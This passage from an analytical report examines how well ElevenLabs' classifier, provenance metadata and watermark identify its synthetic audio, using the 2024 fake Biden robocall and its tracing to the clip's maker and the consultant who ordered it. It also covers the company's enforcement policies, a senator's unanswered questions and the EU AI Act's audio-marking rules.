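The oldest public tool is the AI Speech Classifier, which looks for traits that ElevenLabs' models leave in their audio. The company had promised it for early February 2023. Tuquero (2024), in *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, dates its announcement to 15 June, about four months late.

At launch, ElevenLabs said its classifier was over 99% accurate on unmodified audio. ElevenLabs' *Audio detector* now gives 99% precision and 80% recall for unmodified files, meaning that 99% of the clips the classifier flags came from ElevenLabs, but it misses one in five ElevenLabs clips. On a test with equal numbers of ElevenLabs and other clips, those rates would give an accuracy of about 90%. Either the company used different tests, or the classifier has become worse at recognising ElevenLabs audio.

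A negative result therefore proves little. Suppose a journalist thinks a clip is as likely as not to come from ElevenLabs. On the same evenly mixed test, the tool would miss 20% of ElevenLabs clips and correctly clear about 99.2% of the others. After a negative result, the chance that the clip came from ElevenLabs is still

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.992) ≈ 0.17, or about 17%.

The tool also examines only the first minute of a file, according to ElevenLabs' *AI Speech Classifier*. To check a suspected fake passage in the middle of an interview, a user would need to cut it out and upload it separately.

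Under the C2PA standard, software attaches provenance metadata to a file as a signed statement about how the file was made. Anyone with a compatible reader can check the signature, and the check gives a definite result rather than a probability. But a missing statement doesn't show whether a recording is genuine or fake, because most genuine recordings don't have one and a forger can remove it.

The newest signal is the SynthID watermark, which ElevenLabs began adding in June 2026. Fletcher, in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, describes it as a pattern of sound that people can't hear but the company's detector can find. Fletcher also says that nobody can copy the pattern onto audio from elsewhere, so a politician's opponents couldn't use it to pass off a genuine recording as fake. Fletcher reports a high detection rate and a low false positive rate but gives no figures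 for either.

The table compares what happens to each signal when a clip leaves its original file. The claims about how ordinary editing affects the classifier and the watermark come from ElevenLabs.

| Signal | Trimming, compression or file conversion | Re-recording or a phone line |
|---|---|---|
| AI Speech Classifier | Over 90% accurate at launch after compression or added reverb, less after heavier processing | Noise and lost frequencies can hide the traits it looks for |
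| Provenance metadata (C2PA) | Conversion or uploading to another platform can remove it | Always lost, because only the sound passes through |
| Watermark (SynthID) | Survives | No published result |

ElevenLabs introduced the watermark in phases. According to its *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, the first phase covered speech made by free users and a few paid features, and the company planned to extend the watermark to every plan and audio product during July. Free users can't clone voices, so the first phase left out much of the audio that could impersonate somebody. The elections statement, updated in October, doesn't specify how far the rollout has got.

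Some ElevenLabs audio probably can't be identified by either the watermark or the classifier. Nothing ElevenLabs generated before June 2026 contains the watermark, and an ElevenLabs help page says the classifier is limited to older speech models. A 2025 copy of ElevenLabs' *AI Speech Classifier* page warned that the classifier did not work reliably on audio from Eleven v3. Outsiders may therefore be unable to identify a clip made with that model in early 2026 by either method.

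The free Audio Detector looks for a watermark first and runs the classifier if it finds none. Google's own SynthID checkers, including the one in Gemini, can't yet read ElevenLabs' watermarks, according to ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated*. So a listener has to suspect that a clip came from ElevenLabs before they would know to use its detector. Abusers can also use a public detector to test a clip and keep editing it until the watermark disappears. ElevenLabs requires users to sign in, which might at least leave a record of such attempts.

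### The Biden robocall

The fake Biden call of January 2024 is the best-documented case in which someone had to trace ElevenLabs audio to a person. The timeline comes from the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, which investigated the call. On Saturday 20 January, the political consultant Steve Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance who knew AI software. A little over an hour later, the acquaintance sent back two recordings in an imitation of Biden's voice. By 7:12 p.m. on Sunday, two days before the New Hampshire primary, a calling company had placed 9,581 calls to voters in the state.

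ElevenLabs' public classifier failed to detect the recording of the Biden deepfake that most people had. Bloomberg obtained a copy from the state attorney general on 22 January and ran it through the classifier, which gave a 2% chance that the clip was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024, *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs—valued at $1.1 billion—to ban account*).

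Using a different method, Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, concluded that the audio almost certainly came from ElevenLabs. Its researchers removed background noise and silence, cut the rest into 155 quarter-second segments, and compared them with samples from more than 100 speech generators. When Bloomberg ran Pindrop's cleaned copy through ElevenLabs' classifier, the score rose from 2% to 84%.

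A moderator on ElevenLabs' support channel said the classifier could detect the company's audio only in the raw file. That is hard to reconcile with the launch claim of over 90% accuracy after compression, though a phone line also removes high frequencies and adds noise. In March, Tuquero, a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, tested the attorney general's copy again. The classifier still rated an ElevenLabs origin "very unlikely", at 2%, about six weeks after the company had reportedly traced the clip to one of its users.

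ElevenLabs' internal tracing did much better. The company learned of Pindrop's findings that week, traced the clip to its creator and suspended the account, according to an anonymous source quoted by Murphy and colleagues. ElevenLabs would not comment on the incident. NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024) identified the creator as Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, who showed reporters the company's notice closing his account for "unusual activity". NBC dates the ban to 26 January, five days after the calls and three days after the vote.

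It was also an easy case, because Carpenter had used an account linked to his main email address, the script was distinctive, and the call was national news. ElevenLabs may find it much harder to trace a ten-second plea for money that only one victim heard.

### From the account to the person responsible

The account led to Carpenter, who made the clip, but Kramer had ordered the calls. Carpenter told NBC News that he thought the campaigns had authorised the voices and that he didn't know how Kramer would distribute the audio. He said the clip had taken him less than 20 minutes and cost $1.

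Investigators traced the calls to Kramer through telephone records. They followed them back from Lingo Telecom, which had put them onto the network, to Life Corp. and then to the calling company Voice Broadcasting, whose client was Kramer. The FCC had Life Corp.'s answers by 7 February, more than two weeks before NBC published Carpenter's story. The FCC attributes the finding that the clip came from ElevenLabs to Pindrop and NBC News, not to the company's records. Bloomberg couldn't determine whether ElevenLabs had given Carpenter's payment details to the authorities.

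In ElevenLabs' *집중 조명* ("Spotlight"), a conference report, the company's head of AI safety says that only users who have verified their accounts with bank details can clone voices, and that law enforcement can identify users if necessary. This claim is reasonable for someone who pays with their own card, but not for someone using one of the resold accounts that Recorded Future found for sale. Even a genuine payment record proves only that somebody used the card, not who typed the text or who asked for the clip.

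Carpenter's $150 fee came from the account of Kramer's father, who handled such payments for his son. Texts, emails and Kramer's own statements to investigators connected Kramer to the clip. Carpenter told NBC News that he had deleted his emails with Kramer at Kramer's request, but the FCC obtained copies from Kramer by subpoena.

Identifying Kramer did not lead to a conviction. In September 2024, the FCC fined him $6 million for using a misleading caller ID, an offence that doesn't depend on the call's content. Voters saw a number belonging to the household of a prominent New Hampshire Democrat. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that Lingo Telecom separately agreed to pay $1 million.

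In June 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges, 11 for voter suppression and 11 for impersonating a candidate. He had admitted organising the calls, and testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. According to Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025), Kramer argued that the voter suppression law didn't cover the primary because the national party hadn't sanctioned it. His lawyers added that the message didn't include Biden's name and that Biden wasn't a declared candidate in the primary.

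A civil court, however, ruled against Kramer that November after he failed to appear. The judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from similar conduct nationwide. According to Insurance Journal (2025), he refused to pay the court award or the FCC's fine.

Collecting the fine may now require another trial. The Supreme Court ruled in June that the FCC can impose such penalties, but the person fined must have the option of a jury trial before the government collects, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026).

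### Bans, referrals and appeals

Under its October 2026 policy, ElevenLabs may remove content, or restrict, suspend or end a user's access, without waiting for a court. On its Safety page, the company reserves bans for "persistent or serious violators", so a first minor violation presumably leads to a milder response.

The two documents differ on when ElevenLabs will inform the police. The Safety page says the company refers criminal and other illegal activity to law enforcement. The policy says only that the company may disclose information where the law requires it, or where it believes this is necessary because of a serious risk of offline harm. Victims therefore can't be sure that a report to ElevenLabs will reach the police, and should contact the police directly.

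A ban closes an account but doesn't necessarily keep the person out. About a month after the reported ban, Carpenter used ElevenLabs again, with a reporter's voice, to show NBC News how he had made the Biden clip. NBC doesn't specify whose account he used. To keep banned users out, the company would have to recognise them by something harder to change than an email address, such as a payment card or the voices they upload.

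As of 30 September, users in the EU had six months to appeal against an enforcement action, according to *EU User Six Month Appeals Window* (2026), a record from ConductAtlas, which archives company policies. Appeals matter for tracing as well as moderation, because someone whose account was hijacked could lose it over clips that somebody else made.

### The figures Senator Hassan asked for

In an April 2026 letter published by the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Hassan asked most of the questions an outsider would need answered to judge this part of the system. She asked how many users ElevenLabs had banned for scams, what led to those bans, how it prevented banned users from returning, and when it reported them to law enforcement. She also asked whether law enforcement could learn more about a clip's origin than the public could.

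Hassan also asked how many attempts to clone a voice without consent the company had detected, how many users were involved, and how many of these it had caught before a clone existed and how many only afterwards. That split would be more informative than the number of bans, which can rise because abuse has increased or because detection has improved. If ElevenLabs caught most attempts only afterwards, its safeguards would depend mainly on tracing, which can come late, as it did in the Biden case. She wanted similar figures for No-Go Voices.

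ElevenLabs responded publicly in a short statement to Axios that included none of these figures, and it doesn't appear to have published a fuller reply. Hassan sent similar letters to LOVO, Speechify and Veed, and Axios noted that nobody had accused the four companies of wrongdoing. She asked ElevenLabs in April whether it watermarked its audio, and it began doing so in June. Her letter may not have been the reason, since the EU's marking rules were approaching at the time.

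Testing by a government body could supply some of the missing evidence, but the UK AI Security Institute's research with ElevenLabs is about listeners. In February 2026, ElevenLabs announced a three-year partnership with the institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and gave the institute's researchers access to its voice models. The institute's *Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs* lists two research questions: how well people can tell an AI from a human in live conversation, and how the speaker's perceived identity affects listeners' trust and behaviour.

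The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (June 2026) continues this work but is not legally binding. It doesn't mention tests of the consent check, No-Go Voices or tracing. The institute released a benchmark that month on whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask, but it doesn't cover cloning safeguards. The partnership is therefore no evidence that ElevenLabs' safeguards work, although the company describes them in the same announcement.

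### What the EU now requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act makes one part of this system compulsory by requiring companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic audio in a form that software can read. According to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, systems placed on the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, and older ones had until 2 December. Eleven v4, which ElevenLabs presented in September, must therefore comply from its release, and the company's older speech models must comply from 2 December.

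The watermark and the C2PA metadata are the company's obvious means of complying, and Fletcher presents them that way, pointing to the growing number of jurisdictions that require such marks. It is harder to establish whether ElevenLabs fully complies, because it hasn't published the watermark's coverage or error rates. The company also warns in its documentation that audio from other companies' models, which customers can use through ElevenLabs, generally has no watermark. The duty to mark that audio may fall on those other companies.

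Companies don't have to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, though the European Commission recommends it where technically feasible. The Act also doesn't require the mark to identify an account. If the Biden clip had carried a compliant watermark that survived the phone line, investigators would have learned sooner that the voice was artificial, but they would still have needed ElevenLabs' records to find Carpenter and the telephone records to find Kramer.
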